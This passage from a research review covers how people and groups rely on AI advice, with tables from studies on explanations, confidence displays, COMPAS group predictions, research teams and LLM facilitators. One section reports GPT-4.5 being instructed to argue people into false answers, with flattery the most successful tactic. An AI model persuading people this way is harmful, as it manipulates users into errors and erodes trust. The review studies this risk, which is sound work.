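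In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found much the same with a newer kind of system. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI system that combined a car's photographs and specifications and was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw a separate assessment based on each source, and some saw explanations in ordinary language.

| Addition to the advice | Followed right advice: without → with | Overrode wrong advice: without → with |
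|---|---|---|
| Separate assessments | 69.8% → 74.7% | 41.9% → 35.8% |
| Explanations | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |

Separate assessments raised overall accuracy from about 63% to 65%, a gain that was not statistically significant. Explanations raised it from about 62% to 65%. Neither made people measurably better at telling right advice from wrong. Instead, people followed the system more often, and it was right more often than they were. Always following its advice would have given 75% accuracy.

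The benefit of this kind of transparency therefore depends on how often the machine is right. The separate assessments led to 4.9 more correct decisions per 100 pieces of right advice and 6.1 fewer per 100 pieces of wrong advice. If people responded the same way to a system that was right less than about 55% of the time, the display would make their decisions worse.

People gave particular weight to agreement. When the photographs and specifications agreed, seeing the separate assessments cut the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 37.5% to 25%. When they disagreed, seeing the assessments made no difference. But Mishra and colleagues had arranged the cases so that the system was equally accurate either way. Both assessments also came from the same model, so this looks like the double counting of evidence described earlier. The participants received no feedback, so they could not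 learn what agreement or disagreement meant.

Showing people the expected consequences of a decision may make them more likely to follow wrong advice. Jakubik and colleagues showed some of their 121 participants the profit that an algorithm expected from granting or refusing each loan. These participants followed the advice more often than those who saw no explanation, especially when it was wrong. The study was a pilot that did not require lending experience, but the effect is plausible because a predicted loss in dollars is alarming even when the prediction is bad.

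Evidence on whether citations help people judge advice is mixed. *Is That Clear?* cites work in which sources helped people reject a language model's wrong answers. But *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that citations helped when the model was right and did harm when it was wrong. When the model was right, physicians corrected their own errors 77% of the time if its answer had a supporting citation and 34% if it didn't. When it was wrong, they resisted its answer 35% of the time with a citation and 92% without one. Citations probably help people who read the source and mislead people who treat the citation itself as proof.

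### Displayed confidence

If a machine's confidence is well calibrated, the confidence it displays varies with the quality of its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites experiments in which stating a model's uncertainty helped people notice unreliable advice and reduced over-reliance. In-Mind recommends labels such as low, medium and high, because people often struggle to use percentages. But the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant overall effect of showing confidence.

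One reason may be that displaying an algorithm's confidence leads people to follow less wrong advice but reject more right advice. Suppose an algorithm assesses 80 of 100 applicants correctly. It reports low confidence in 30 of its assessments, of which 17 are right and 13 are wrong. A panel that used to follow all its advice now ignores those 30 assessments and decides for itself.

| Panel's own accuracy on the 30 | Wrong advice corrected | Right advice spoiled | Total correct |
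|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 9 | 5 | 84 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 8.5 | 78 |

Over-reliance falls in both rows, so both would look like successes if it were the only measure. But in the second row, the panel makes worse decisions than before. The panel gains from the display only if it is more accurate than the machine on the cases where the machine is unsure, which here means getting more than 17 of the 30 right. Those may also be the cases people find hardest.

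### Answering first, and other ways to slow people down

The most direct remedy for anchoring is to withhold the advice until the person has given an answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021, along with making people wait for the advice or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people liked them less. That matters outside the laboratory, because users who dislike having to answer first can enter anything to get to the advice.

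Answering first can also anchor people to their own answers. In the knee-scan study, the radiologists who kept their wrong answers had all committed to a diagnosis before they saw the machine's. Nobody compared them with radiologists who saw the advice first, so the order may not be the cause. But when a machine is more accurate than its users, a design that encourages them to keep their first answers could easily lead them to keep wrong ones.

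Simple reminders have achieved little. In a second flight experiment with 144 students, Skitka added the word "Verify" to the aid's instructions for some students and told others during training that they must check every instruction. Neither reminder reliably reduced commission errors, and neither did a second crew member. Explaining omission and commission errors to students beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six but had no effect on omission errors. Omission errors occur when the aid is silent, so there is no wrong instruction for a trained person to be suspicious of.

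### Language models as advisers

Several of these findings hold for language models. People still start with high trust and withdraw it when they see errors, but they need to learn the right answers to see those errors. With feedback, participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues sided with a consistently helpful model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and a model's record had no reliable effect on whether participants sided with it.

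Even feedback protected people only partly. After four conversations in which the model had been wrong every time, 61% of students still switched to its answer on the final question, compared with about 40% expected by chance. After four conversations in which it had been right, 96% switched when it argued for a false answer. A reliable record therefore made people more likely to accept the first serious error, as the correct suggestions at the start of the mammography experiment may also have done.

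Answering before talking to the model also gave participants limited protection. They all recorded an answer and how confident they were in it first. The more confident they were, the less often the model changed their minds, whether or not their answer was right.

The older machines gave a number, a category or a short instruction, while a language model can argue back. Jones and colleagues found conversations substantially more persuasive than a bare statement of the model's answer. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, and people who enjoy effortful thinking resisted best. The model, GPT-4.5, was instructed to persuade, which ordinary assistants are not, so the rates reflect what it can do rather than how often it misleads people in normal use. However, GPT-4.5 is well behind current models, which may be more persuasive. Participants also had no second task during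 the conversations, so the study did not measure how much workload would add to over-reliance.

Participants often recognised a bad adviser without understanding what was wrong with it. Students who had talked to the consistently wrong model rated it unreliable, but they thought it about equally likely that it had made mistakes and that someone had instructed it to mislead them.

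## Do groups use machine advice better than individuals do?

The evidence does not show that groups use machine advice better than individuals do. In the largest direct comparison, groups followed a machine's advice more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and the two were about equally accurate. In a much smaller experiment, wrong advice misled groups less often than it misled individuals. The two experiments differed in several ways, including whether people answered before they saw the advice and whether anyone could prove an answer right.

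### More people to check, or less checking by each

Suppose a recruiter working alone catches 60% of the serious mistakes in an algorithm's ranking. Three panel members who check just as carefully, and independently, will together catch 94% (1 − 0.4³). But each member may check less carefully because they know two colleagues have the same files, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. If each member's chance of catching a mistake falls to 26%, the panel will catch about 60%, no more than the recruiter did alone.

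A group member who notices a mistake in the algorithm's ranking must also mention it and persuade the others. If the other two have already accepted the ranking, that member is outnumbered, and the algorithm's ranking seems to count as another vote against them.

In the second flight experiment described earlier, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt tested whether having a partner would guard against automation bias. Two-person crews missed events that the aid failed to announce, and followed its wrong instructions, about as often as people flying alone.

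In the first experiment, students flying alone caught 35% of the aid's wrong instructions and 60% of the events it missed, so two people checking independently at those rates would catch 58% and 84%. Diffusion of responsibility could explain why the crews got no such benefit, but so could correlated errors. If both crew members are busiest at the same moments, they will miss the same events even if neither is relying on the other.

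### Groups predicting who would reoffend

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, compared groups with individuals. They recruited 326 people online to predict whether criminal defendants in Florida would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw a short profile of each defendant, including age, race, charge and criminal record, and a yes-or-no prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool that several American states have used.

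The participants first practised alone on eight defendants and learned the true outcome each time. COMPAS was right about five of the eight. Everyone then judged six more defendants without learning the outcomes, 93 people alone and 233 in 92 groups. The group members discussed each case in a text chat and could not move on until they all chose the same answer. The researchers had planned groups of three, but 43 groups had only two members because people dropped out.

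| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Agreed with COMPAS overall | 60% | 73% |
| Agreed when COMPAS was right | 63% | 76% |
| Agreed when COMPAS was wrong | 53% | 68% |

The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance, but the differences in agreement were all statistically significant. Groups under-relied on COMPAS less than individuals did and over-relied on it more. They were no better at telling right advice from wrong. Groups agreed with COMPAS 8 points more often when it was right than when it was wrong, compared with 10 points for individuals.

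Compared with individuals, groups were 13 points more accurate when COMPAS was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong, so following it more could help them only if it was right more than about 54% of the time. It was right on 56.7% of the 30 profiles in the main task, so the extra agreement made little difference to accuracy. With an algorithm that was right 80% of the time, the same behaviour would make groups about 7 points more accurate than individuals. Relying more on the machine is therefore a fault only when the machine is inaccurate or when the group could have spotted its mistakes.

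Simple voting would explain part of the increase. If three people each independently follow right advice 63% of the time and wrong advice 53% of the time, a majority will follow right advice 69% of the time and wrong advice 54% of the time. The groups followed right advice 76% of the time and wrong advice 68% of the time, so something about discussing the case, or having to agree, made them follow wrong advice much more often than a vote would have.

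The experiment can't show whether COMPAS improved the groups' decisions, because no group worked without it. In a pilot, people working alone without COMPAS got 47.5% of these cases right. The groups got 57.8% right, about one point more than COMPAS itself, but groups without it might also have scored above 47.5%.

### The machine as starting point and tiebreaker

In the chat logs, many discussions started with someone agreeing or disagreeing with COMPAS's prediction, which may help explain how the groups came to rely on it. The design encouraged discussions that started this way, since a bot posted the prediction as the first message in every chat. Some members argued for or against the prediction, while others formed their own view and cited COMPAS as support. Some groups never mentioned it.

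Some groups used the machine to settle disagreements. In one discussion, one person leaned towards predicting that a car thief would reoffend and another thought he would not. A third wrote "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine", and the first said they would go along with the others. Nobody had found a reason to think that COMPAS was right about this defendant.

Breaking a tie this way can be sensible, but it helps only if both members have formed their own views first. Suppose two panel members each judge 70% of applicants correctly and an algorithm judges 72% correctly, all with independent errors. The members agree on the right answer 49% of the time and split 42% of the time. If they use the algorithm's answer to settle the splits, the panel's accuracy is 79%, compared with 70% if they toss a coin. But if one member just repeats the algorithm's answer, the panel always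 ends up with that answer, because the algorithm also settles any disagreement with the other member. The panel's accuracy is then 72%.

Groups sometimes overruled COMPAS, and when they were right to do so, they were more confident than individuals (4.09 against 3.81 on a five-point scale). In one case, two members followed another member who pointed out that the defendant had only one earlier offence, committed as a juvenile. Chiang and colleagues suggest that groups accept the machine's answer when members hold weak and conflicting opinions, and reject it when one member strongly disagrees. The logs are consistent with this explanation, but the researchers did not test it.

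They also asked participants to divide the credit or blame for each prediction on a pie chart. After correct predictions, group members gave the machine more credit and themselves less than individuals did. After wrong predictions, the division of blame did not differ significantly. However, the measure compares each person's share with an equal split. Someone who took half the blame when working alone would score the same as a group member who took a third and left the rest to the machine and teammates. Each member may therefore still have felt less responsible in a group.

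Groups were fairer than individuals by one measure. Individuals were 14 points less accurate about Black defendants than about White ones, while the gap for groups was 1.8 points. Groups and individuals did not differ significantly on most other measures of fairness, including how often they predicted that a Black defendant would reoffend.

### Did varied groups resist the machine?

A machine's advice might sway a group less if its members think differently. To test this, Chiang and colleagues estimated how much a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge influenced each participant, using predictions the participants had made alone, without COMPAS, a few days earlier. They called a group highly diverse if even its two most similar members leaned in opposing directions.

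The 13 highly diverse groups agreed with COMPAS 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the other 79 groups. The diverse groups were not measurably more accurate. When two defendants differed only in race, the diverse groups tended to rate the Black defendant as lower risk, while the other groups rated the two about equally.

Chiang and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this exploratory comparison. The definition of diversity also favours small groups, because two people can lean in opposing directions more easily than every pair among three can, so part of the difference may be due to group size. Diversity here meant that members used race and charge differently, whereas members in a hidden profile hold different facts.

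### Groups that answered before seeing the advice

Natali, Marconi and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, a study in which 46 master's students solved 19 logic puzzles. A simulated chatbot gave an answer and a reason for each puzzle. It was right on 13 (68.4%), including the first nine, which gave the students time to trust it before it made a mistake.

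Everyone first answered each puzzle privately. The 22 students working alone then saw the advice and gave a final answer. The rest worked in groups of four, some of which saw the advice before discussing the puzzle and some after. The paper reports six groups, but its statistics imply seven, of which three saw the advice first and four discussed the puzzle first.

The students working alone finished with 69% of their answers correct, about the same as the chatbot. The groups that saw the advice first reached 79%, and those that discussed first reached 75%. Groups abandoned right answers for the chatbot's wrong ones less often than individuals did, which is the opposite of the pattern with COMPAS, where groups followed wrong advice more. Groups and individuals did not differ significantly in how often they kept a wrong answer when the chatbot's was right.

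Together, the groups got about 77% of 133 answers right, compared with 69% of 418 for individuals, but a gap of that size could be due to chance. Four people may also solve more puzzles than one without using the advice any better.

The groups that discussed first are more informative because they recorded a verdict before seeing the advice, a baseline that most studies of groups lack.

| Stage, for the four groups that discussed first | Wrong answers out of 76 | Correct |
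|---|---|---|
| Private answers, combined by confidence | 38 | 50% |
| After one minute of discussion | 32 | 58% |
| After the advice and another minute | 19 | 75% |

The groups alone scored 58%, the machine 68% and the two together 75%, which would be complementarity. But the margin over the machine was not statistically significant, and it comes from four groups. Natali and colleagues conclude that discussion with peers helps performance most, but by their own counts discussion removed fewer errors (six) than the advice and the further minute of talk did together (thirteen).

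### Should the group see the advice before or after it talks?

A group that sees the machine's advice first may anchor its whole discussion on that advice, while a group that sees the advice last may defend a verdict it has already reached. Natali and colleagues found signs of both. The groups that discussed first abandoned fewer correct answers because of wrong advice, but rejected more correct advice.

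Neither order, advice first or discussion first, clearly led to more accurate decisions. The groups that saw the advice first finished 4 points higher, but they had started 8 points higher, so the groups that discussed first improved more. With so few groups, either difference could be due to chance. The groups that saw the advice first also had two minutes to discuss it, while the others had one. Natali and colleagues suspect that early discussion made groups less willing to change their opinions, but a shortage of time could have had the same effect.

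A larger experiment shows that advice can still help after people have talked. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024), in *When in Doubt!*, put 256 people into pairs and asked them to choose the most efficient of ten travel routes. Each pair made a decision, saw advice from an imperfect AI system and decided again. The task had either four or eight constraints, such as fares and travel times, and described conditions such as traffic with either exact values or only ranges and probabilities.

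Accuracy improved after the advice in all four versions, especially those with eight constraints. The pairs that improved more did not simply agree with the system more, so Salimzadeh and Gadiraju attribute the gain to pairs combining the advice with their own reasoning. Complex and uncertain tasks made pairs less accurate and more likely to disagree with the system. Uncertainty also lengthened their discussions after the advice. The experiment did not include people working alone or pairs that saw the advice first, so it can't show which order is better.

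### Giving the machine a vote

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Competent but Rigid*, made the machine a member of the group. In each of ten groups, two English teachers and an AI system ranked three student essays. A model trained on graded essays supplied the system's scores and reasons, and a hidden researcher followed fixed rules to decide when it spoke. All three members presented a ranking, discussed the essays and had an equal vote.

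Nine of the ten groups ended with the ranking the machine proposed at the start. Of the 11 teachers who initially ranked the essays differently, seven switched to the machine's ranking. The voting rule accounts for much of the machine's apparent influence. In seven groups, one teacher already agreed with the machine before the discussion, and in another both did. The machine's ranking therefore began with a majority in eight of the ten groups, and would have won there even if nobody had changed their mind.

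In five of the seven split groups, the lone dissenting teacher adopted the majority's ranking, and in the other two the dissenter moved towards it. Dissenters often said that the other teacher, not the machine, had persuaded them. But one said she still disagreed after hearing her colleague, and began to doubt herself only when she saw that the machine had given the same ranking. Half the teachers said that the machine's training on about a thousand essays made it more credible.

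The experiment had no comparison group with a third teacher in the machine's place, so it can't show whether a machine creates more pressure to conform than a person would. Essay rankings also have no correct answer, so the switches can't be judged right or wrong. But Zheng and colleagues cite a 2000 experiment by Lori Foster and Michael Coovert in which a simulated agent's recommendations swayed student groups whether or not the recommendations were true.

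The teachers also wanted the machine to settle disputes. Two who disagreed about whether an essay was off-topic asked for its opinion, but it could only quote sentences that had affected its score. Many found that it did not follow the discussion or take account of their arguments. A current language model could do much better at this, which might make it both more useful and more persuasive. Eight of the 20 teachers supported giving the machine an equal vote, and five strongly opposed it. One opponent feared that people already in awe of its data would in effect give it more than one vote.

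### Agreement among several machines

Several AI advisers can form a majority by themselves. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested this on 348 individuals rather than on groups. Participants predicted someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They answered, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and answered again. Each adviser was right 70% of the time.

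People gave better final answers with three advisers than with one on two of the three tasks. About 74% of answers were correct with three advisers and 71% with one on income, and 68% and 64% on dating. Having five advisers brought no further significant improvement. Whether the advisers agreed mattered more than how many there were. The table covers people who saw three advisers and whose first answer differed from the one most of the advisers gave.

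| Task | Corrected a wrong answer when the majority was right: advisers split → unanimous | Kept a right answer when the majority was wrong: advisers split → unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 46% → 90% | 60% → 21% |
| Reoffending | 31% → 54% | 75% → 42% |
| Dating | 37% → 59% | 65% → 32% |

One dissenting adviser made people much more likely to keep a right answer, but also less likely to correct a wrong one. With five advisers, a single dissenter again reduced agreement with the majority on the reoffending and dating tasks. When the five split three to two, their advice no longer improved accuracy.

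Following a unanimous panel was often reasonable, since unanimous panels of five were highly accurate. But all the advisers were simple models trained on the same 500 cases, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts. Participants rarely reported feeling pressured, with average ratings below 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Most of them probably took agreement as a sign that the advice was right, and felt no need to fit in.

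This suggests that giving a human group three algorithms instead of one would not necessarily make its members more critical. If the three usually agree, a member with a good objection will face a larger majority.

### Research teams looking for errors

The experiments so far used short tasks, and most participants had little expertise in them. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, instead randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours to check a published social science paper. Each team tried to reproduce selected results from the original data and code, looked for coding errors, and proposed two further tests of the findings.

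Human-only teams worked without AI, and AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and were not allowed to read the paper, code or data themselves.

| Average result | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
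| Proposed two good further tests | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors (those that could affect the paper's conclusions) as the human-only teams, a statistically significant difference. They did about as well on everything else, so an employer who judged them by whether they reproduced the results would have missed the problem.

Diffusion of responsibility is one possible reason. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that members may have shifted some responsibility to the AI, but also that researchers without it may have tried harder to prove their worth. In later focus groups, AI-assisted participants described delegating small tasks such as routine code while keeping control of the reasoning. Teams that used ChatGPT more also tended to find more errors, although the difference was not statistically significant. If relying on the AI had been the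 main cause, one would expect those teams to find fewer.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. Results varied greatly between teams, and human-only teams using the statistics program Stata found far more major errors than any others. Human-only and AI-assisted teams did not differ significantly in the share of already known errors they missed.

The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, so the 37% is weak evidence of what AI-led teams could do with current models. Whether people check the AI's work still matters, because they may look even less closely when a system makes fewer mistakes. The experiment measured how AI affected teams, but it included no researchers working alone, so it can't show whether teams use AI better than individuals do.

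### Why the results disagree

The COMPAS and logic-puzzle experiments conflict partly because they measured over-reliance differently. Chiang and colleagues counted a group as over-relying whenever its final answer matched a wrong prediction, even if its members would have given that answer anyway. In their pilot, unaided people agreed with COMPAS 42% of the time. Natali and colleagues counted only cases where people started with a right answer and gave it up.

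The kind of task probably matters more. Someone who solves a logic puzzle can show the others why the answer is right, so one correct member may be enough, but nobody can prove that a particular defendant will reoffend. When a group is stuck on such a question, members can easily settle it by accepting the machine's answer, with little embarrassment. The puzzle groups also met in person, whereas the COMPAS groups were anonymous strangers typing to one another, with a bonus for correct answers but no future meetings to care about. Teams that handle such cases every day, such as child protection teams, may behave differently.

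Members of the puzzle groups had also committed to private answers before they saw any advice. If members see the advice first, the group can't tell whether their agreement reflects several judgements or one machine's. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving individuals and groups both kinds of task, with and without a private first answer, and by including groups that receive no advice, but none of these studies did so.

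A hiring panel is more like the COMPAS groups, since it has to agree on a candidate and nobody can prove who is best. It can at least have each member write down a ranking before anyone sees the algorithm's. The panel would then know whether it was divided beforehand, and whether the algorithm's ranking broke a tie or created the majority. But members may defend what they wrote, as the radiologists reading knee scans seem to have done.

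## Can a machine improve a group's discussion without recommending an answer?

A machine that facilitates a discussion can get people to share more of what they know, but experiments have had mixed results on whether this improves their decisions. The largest found no improvement. A smaller one found a large improvement, though mostly because more groups reached agreement. Since the machine gives no answer of its own, these experiments can test only for augmentation.

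### What a facilitator does

*Facilitated Work Groups* (Phillips and Phillips, 1993) describes a facilitator as someone who contributes to a meeting's process and structure but not its content. The facilitator of a hiring panel might ask a quiet member about the second candidate, or point out that the panel has spent twenty minutes on one reference, but would not argue for a candidate.

According to Phillips and Phillips, a group has an emotional life because each member feels a tension between what is best for the group and what they want for themselves. To understand it, the facilitator observes what people say and do, attends to the relationships between them and stays aware of his or her own feelings. Phillips and Phillips thought it obvious that computers could not do this or judge when to intervene. They assigned computers to store, display and pass on information, which would free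 the members to make judgements and the facilitator to watch the group.

A language model can now do some of a facilitator's work. It can read every message in a chat, identify who has said nothing and write to that person by name. In the experiments described here it worked only with text, so it missed the tone of voice and body language that a human facilitator relies on. But most meetings have no facilitator, partly because of the cost. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) found in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* that American facilitators listed in one directory typically charged $1,500 to $3,000 a day.

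### More facts, but no better decisions

Alsobay and colleagues gave 281 groups of five a hidden profile task, with the facts split among the members. Each group had ten minutes of text chat to choose which of three fictional cities should host a sporting event. There were ten facts about each city. If each favourable fact counts as +1 and each unfavourable fact as −1, Eldoron scores 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But Myloria scored highest on each member's own set of facts, so all five started with reason to favour the same wrong city.

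Some groups had no help, and others saw a one-time reminder to share what they knew. A third set had a sixth participant as facilitator, and a fourth had OpenAI's GPT-4o in that role. Neither facilitator had any information about the cities. The core instructions for both were to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to keep track of the pros and cons. GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

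| | No help | Reminder | Human facilitator | GPT-4o facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member contributed a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Facts shared pointed to the best city | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| Group chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more facts than unaided groups, without sending more messages. The extra facts seem to have come largely from people who would otherwise have contributed nothing.

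The differences in the final choice could easily be due to chance. With 70 groups in each of these two conditions, the data are consistent with GPT-4o making groups anywhere from about 23 percentage points less likely to about 6 points more likely to choose the best city. A large benefit in this setting is therefore improbable.

The second and third rows of the table show that groups often failed to use the facts they shared. Among the groups with GPT-4o, 63% mentioned facts that added up in favor of Eldoron, but only 23% chose it. In 1996, Dennis found the same gap between sharing facts and using them. Facts about Myloria were also nearly twice as strongly associated with the choice between the two cities as facts about Eldoron. Members may have held on to their first preference, which would explain this difference, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

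### A facilitator that decides when to speak

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) reported a much better result from 138 groups of three. In their hidden-profile task, each group chose among three candidates for a university post. Each candidate was rated average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, such as publications and teaching. All three members saw the ratings for four attributes, and each member privately saw the ratings for two more. The instructions defined the best candidate as the one with the highest number of "exceptional" ratings. Candidate A had four and the others had three each.

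A third of the groups had no facilitator. Another third had one that wrote to the whole group, and in the rest each member had a private one. OpenAI's GPT-5 did the facilitating in two stages, first scoring the possible messages and then writing one if it seemed useful:

1. Every ten seconds, the system checks the chat for new messages. When it finds one, the model reads the conversation and gives three possible interventions a score from 0 to 100 for how helpful each would be at that moment.
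2. If the highest score is above 70, the model writes that message, in fewer than 75 words. Otherwise it stays silent.
3. Before posting, the system checks whether anyone has written in the meantime. If so, it discards the message and starts again with the updated conversation.

The first possible intervention is a summary, which scores higher when people are discussing several things at once or ask what they have covered. The second is a nudge to a particular member, for when one or two people dominate or someone has named no specific attributes. The third is a dissenting message supporting a rival candidate, for when everyone agrees quickly and nobody has objected. Each type scores lower if the facilitator has recently used it.

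Suppose all three members settle on candidate B within a few messages. The model might score a summary at 45, a nudge at 30 and dissent at 85. It would then write a message describing another candidate's strengths. If a member raises an objection while the model is writing, the system drops the message, and the dissent score should fall because the group is now disagreeing without help.

Of the 46 groups without a facilitator, 15 (32.6%) voted unanimously for the best candidate. In each of the other two conditions, 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) did. Participants rated the shared facilitator higher than the private one, and some who had a private one disliked not knowing what it was telling the others.

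### Better judgement, or more agreement?

This outcome counts a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, so a two-to-one vote for that candidate counts as a failure. A facilitator could therefore raise the success rate merely by helping groups agree.

Córdova and colleagues report how much facilitation raised the odds of a unanimous vote, but not how individuals voted. With 46 groups in each condition, those figures imply the following counts.

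| | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous for the best candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous for another candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Split vote | 23 | 9 | 8 |
| Unanimous groups that were right | 65% | 70% | 68% |

Facilitation greatly reduced the number of split votes, but unanimous groups were only slightly more likely to be right. If unanimous groups had been right 65% of the time in every condition, each kind of facilitation would still have produced 24 or 25 correct groups. Greater agreement therefore accounts for nine or ten of the eleven extra correct groups. With facilitation, more groups also agreed on the wrong candidate.

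Helping a divided panel agree is useful if the employer needs a unanimous decision, but the benefit could be much smaller if a majority is enough. If half the split groups in each condition had two votes for the best candidate, a majority rule would have given the right answer in 58% of groups without a facilitator and about 66% with one, a gain of 8 points instead of 24.

The chat logs provide some evidence of better information sharing, but mainly with the shared facilitator. Groups with the shared facilitator mentioned an average of 2.3 of the six private ratings for candidate A, compared with 1.7 in unaided groups and 1.9 in groups with private facilitators. Every member had seen enough to tell that A had the most exceptional ratings in 15 unaided groups, 19 groups with the shared facilitator and 12 groups with private ones. Yet just as many groups chose correctly with private facilitators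 as with the shared one. Córdova and colleagues suggest that private messages may help members act on limited knowledge, for example by repeating facts that count against a member's first preference. The increase in agreement could be a simpler explanation.

### Why the two experiments disagree

After the discussion, each member of Alsobay's groups reported what the group had decided. All five gave the same answer in 254 of the 281 groups, which left little room to improve through agreement. Córdova's participants voted separately, and half of the unaided groups split. This difference in measurement could explain much of the apparent conflict between the two experiments.

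The groups also began from different positions. Alsobay's facilitator had to help people abandon a city that everyone had reason to favour. In Córdova's task, each of the three members had facts favouring a different candidate, so one member already had reason to prefer the right candidate and there was no initial majority to overcome. This may have made the task easier, since Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that groups made better decisions in hidden-profile tasks when members disagreed beforehand.

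Córdova's participants also knew how to weigh the information they shared, because the best candidate was by definition the one with the most exceptional ratings. The facilitator's summaries listed how many exceptional ratings the group had mentioned for each candidate. Once the relevant facts were in the chat, the summary came close to displaying the answer, even though the model had not been given it in advance. Alsobay's participants had to decide how much high humidity should count against a city with friendly residents, and a list of pros and cons does not settle that. Real hiring panels rarely have a rule as simple as Córdova's.

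The shared facilitator also had the advantage of information about which member held which attributes, though not the ratings, so it could direct questions about a candidate's teaching to the right person. An employer could give a facilitator similar information if, for example, one panel member had called the referees and another had marked the written test.

Group size, timing and the model may matter too. Both tasks involved thirty facts, but five people sharing ten minutes have less time each than three people sharing seven or eight, as Córdova's groups typically did. GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4o, and a facilitator that waits until it has something useful to add should interrupt less than one that posts on a schedule. But neither experiment varied any of these features separately. A better test would run both facilitators on both tasks and record every individual vote.

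A third experiment offers some evidence on when a machine facilitator should speak. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, had a language model study recorded group conversations and write its own rules for when to speak. They tried the rules with 154 new groups of three. The facilitator took 25% fewer turns than earlier versions with hand-written instructions, and participants reported less friction and felt more comfortable speaking. A facilitator can apparently say less without annoying people or making them feel less productive. But Liu and colleagues compared groups from two separate studies, neither of which included groups without a facilitator, and the tasks had no correct answers.

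### Arguing with the machine or with the majority

The dissenting messages in Córdova's experiment are a form of devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the prevailing view to test it. People who play this role often argue unconvincingly because they don't believe what they are saying, and they may worry about how the group will see them. A machine can play the role so that no group member has to.

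In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) combined this kind of process support with machine advice. They asked 120 groups of two or three people to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and gave them a recommendation from a model called RiskComp. Unlike in the earlier COMPAS experiment, members made their own predictions before they saw the model's. They then discussed the case and could change their predictions before the group decided by majority.

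Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the others, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 played this role, challenging either RiskComp's recommendation or the majority's first answer. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or took part throughout. The interactive version checked each new message and replied only if it contained an argument for the position under challenge.

| Devil's advocate | Accuracy compared with groups that had none |
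|---|---|
| Challenges the machine, interactive | Significantly higher |
| Challenges the machine, opening criticisms only | No significant difference |
| Challenges the majority, interactive | No significant difference |
| Challenges the majority, opening criticisms only | No significant difference |

The one statistically significant gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about 7 percentage points for right-or-wrong predictions. The evidence for it is weak because a gain that large would appear by chance nearly 5% of the time if the devil's advocate had no effect, and this was one of four comparisons.

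No version of the devil's advocate significantly changed how often groups followed wrong recommendations, so the experiment does not show that it reduces over-reliance. Chiang and colleagues had trained RiskComp on data that left out Black defendants with fewer than ten prior offences. In the experiment, RiskComp was right about only 37.5% of these defendants, compared with 62.5% of the others. The gain from the devil's advocate appeared mainly among the others, where groups needed less help. Chiang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 RiskComp's predictions but no information about the gap in the training data. They suggest that telling it more about that data might help.

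A devil's advocate that opposes every recommendation gives no sign of which ones are wrong. If the recommendations are right 80% of the time, it argues for the wrong answer 80% of the time. It can help only by making people re-examine the case and notice evidence for or against the advice. The interactive critic in RiskComp led to longer discussions, and in the chat logs it asked people for evidence and corrected misread facts.

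Participants who used RiskComp's interactive critic had the highest accuracy but gave the lowest ratings to their own performance and to the usefulness of their teammates' comments. Other people may welcome an artificial dissenter more. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes one in groups with unequal power. Some junior members said it made them feel less alone in disagreeing, but their psychological safety (how safe they felt speaking up) did not increase significantly.

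### How the Habermas Machine finds common ground

Some group decisions have no correct answer. If five people disagree about lowering the voting age to 16, a machine might still help them find something they can all accept. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a Google DeepMind system that does this by writing statements for a group to endorse. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

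Members never talk to one another. Each communicates privately with the machine, much as a mediator in a dispute may meet each side separately. One question takes about fifteen minutes:

1. Each member spends five minutes writing a short opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
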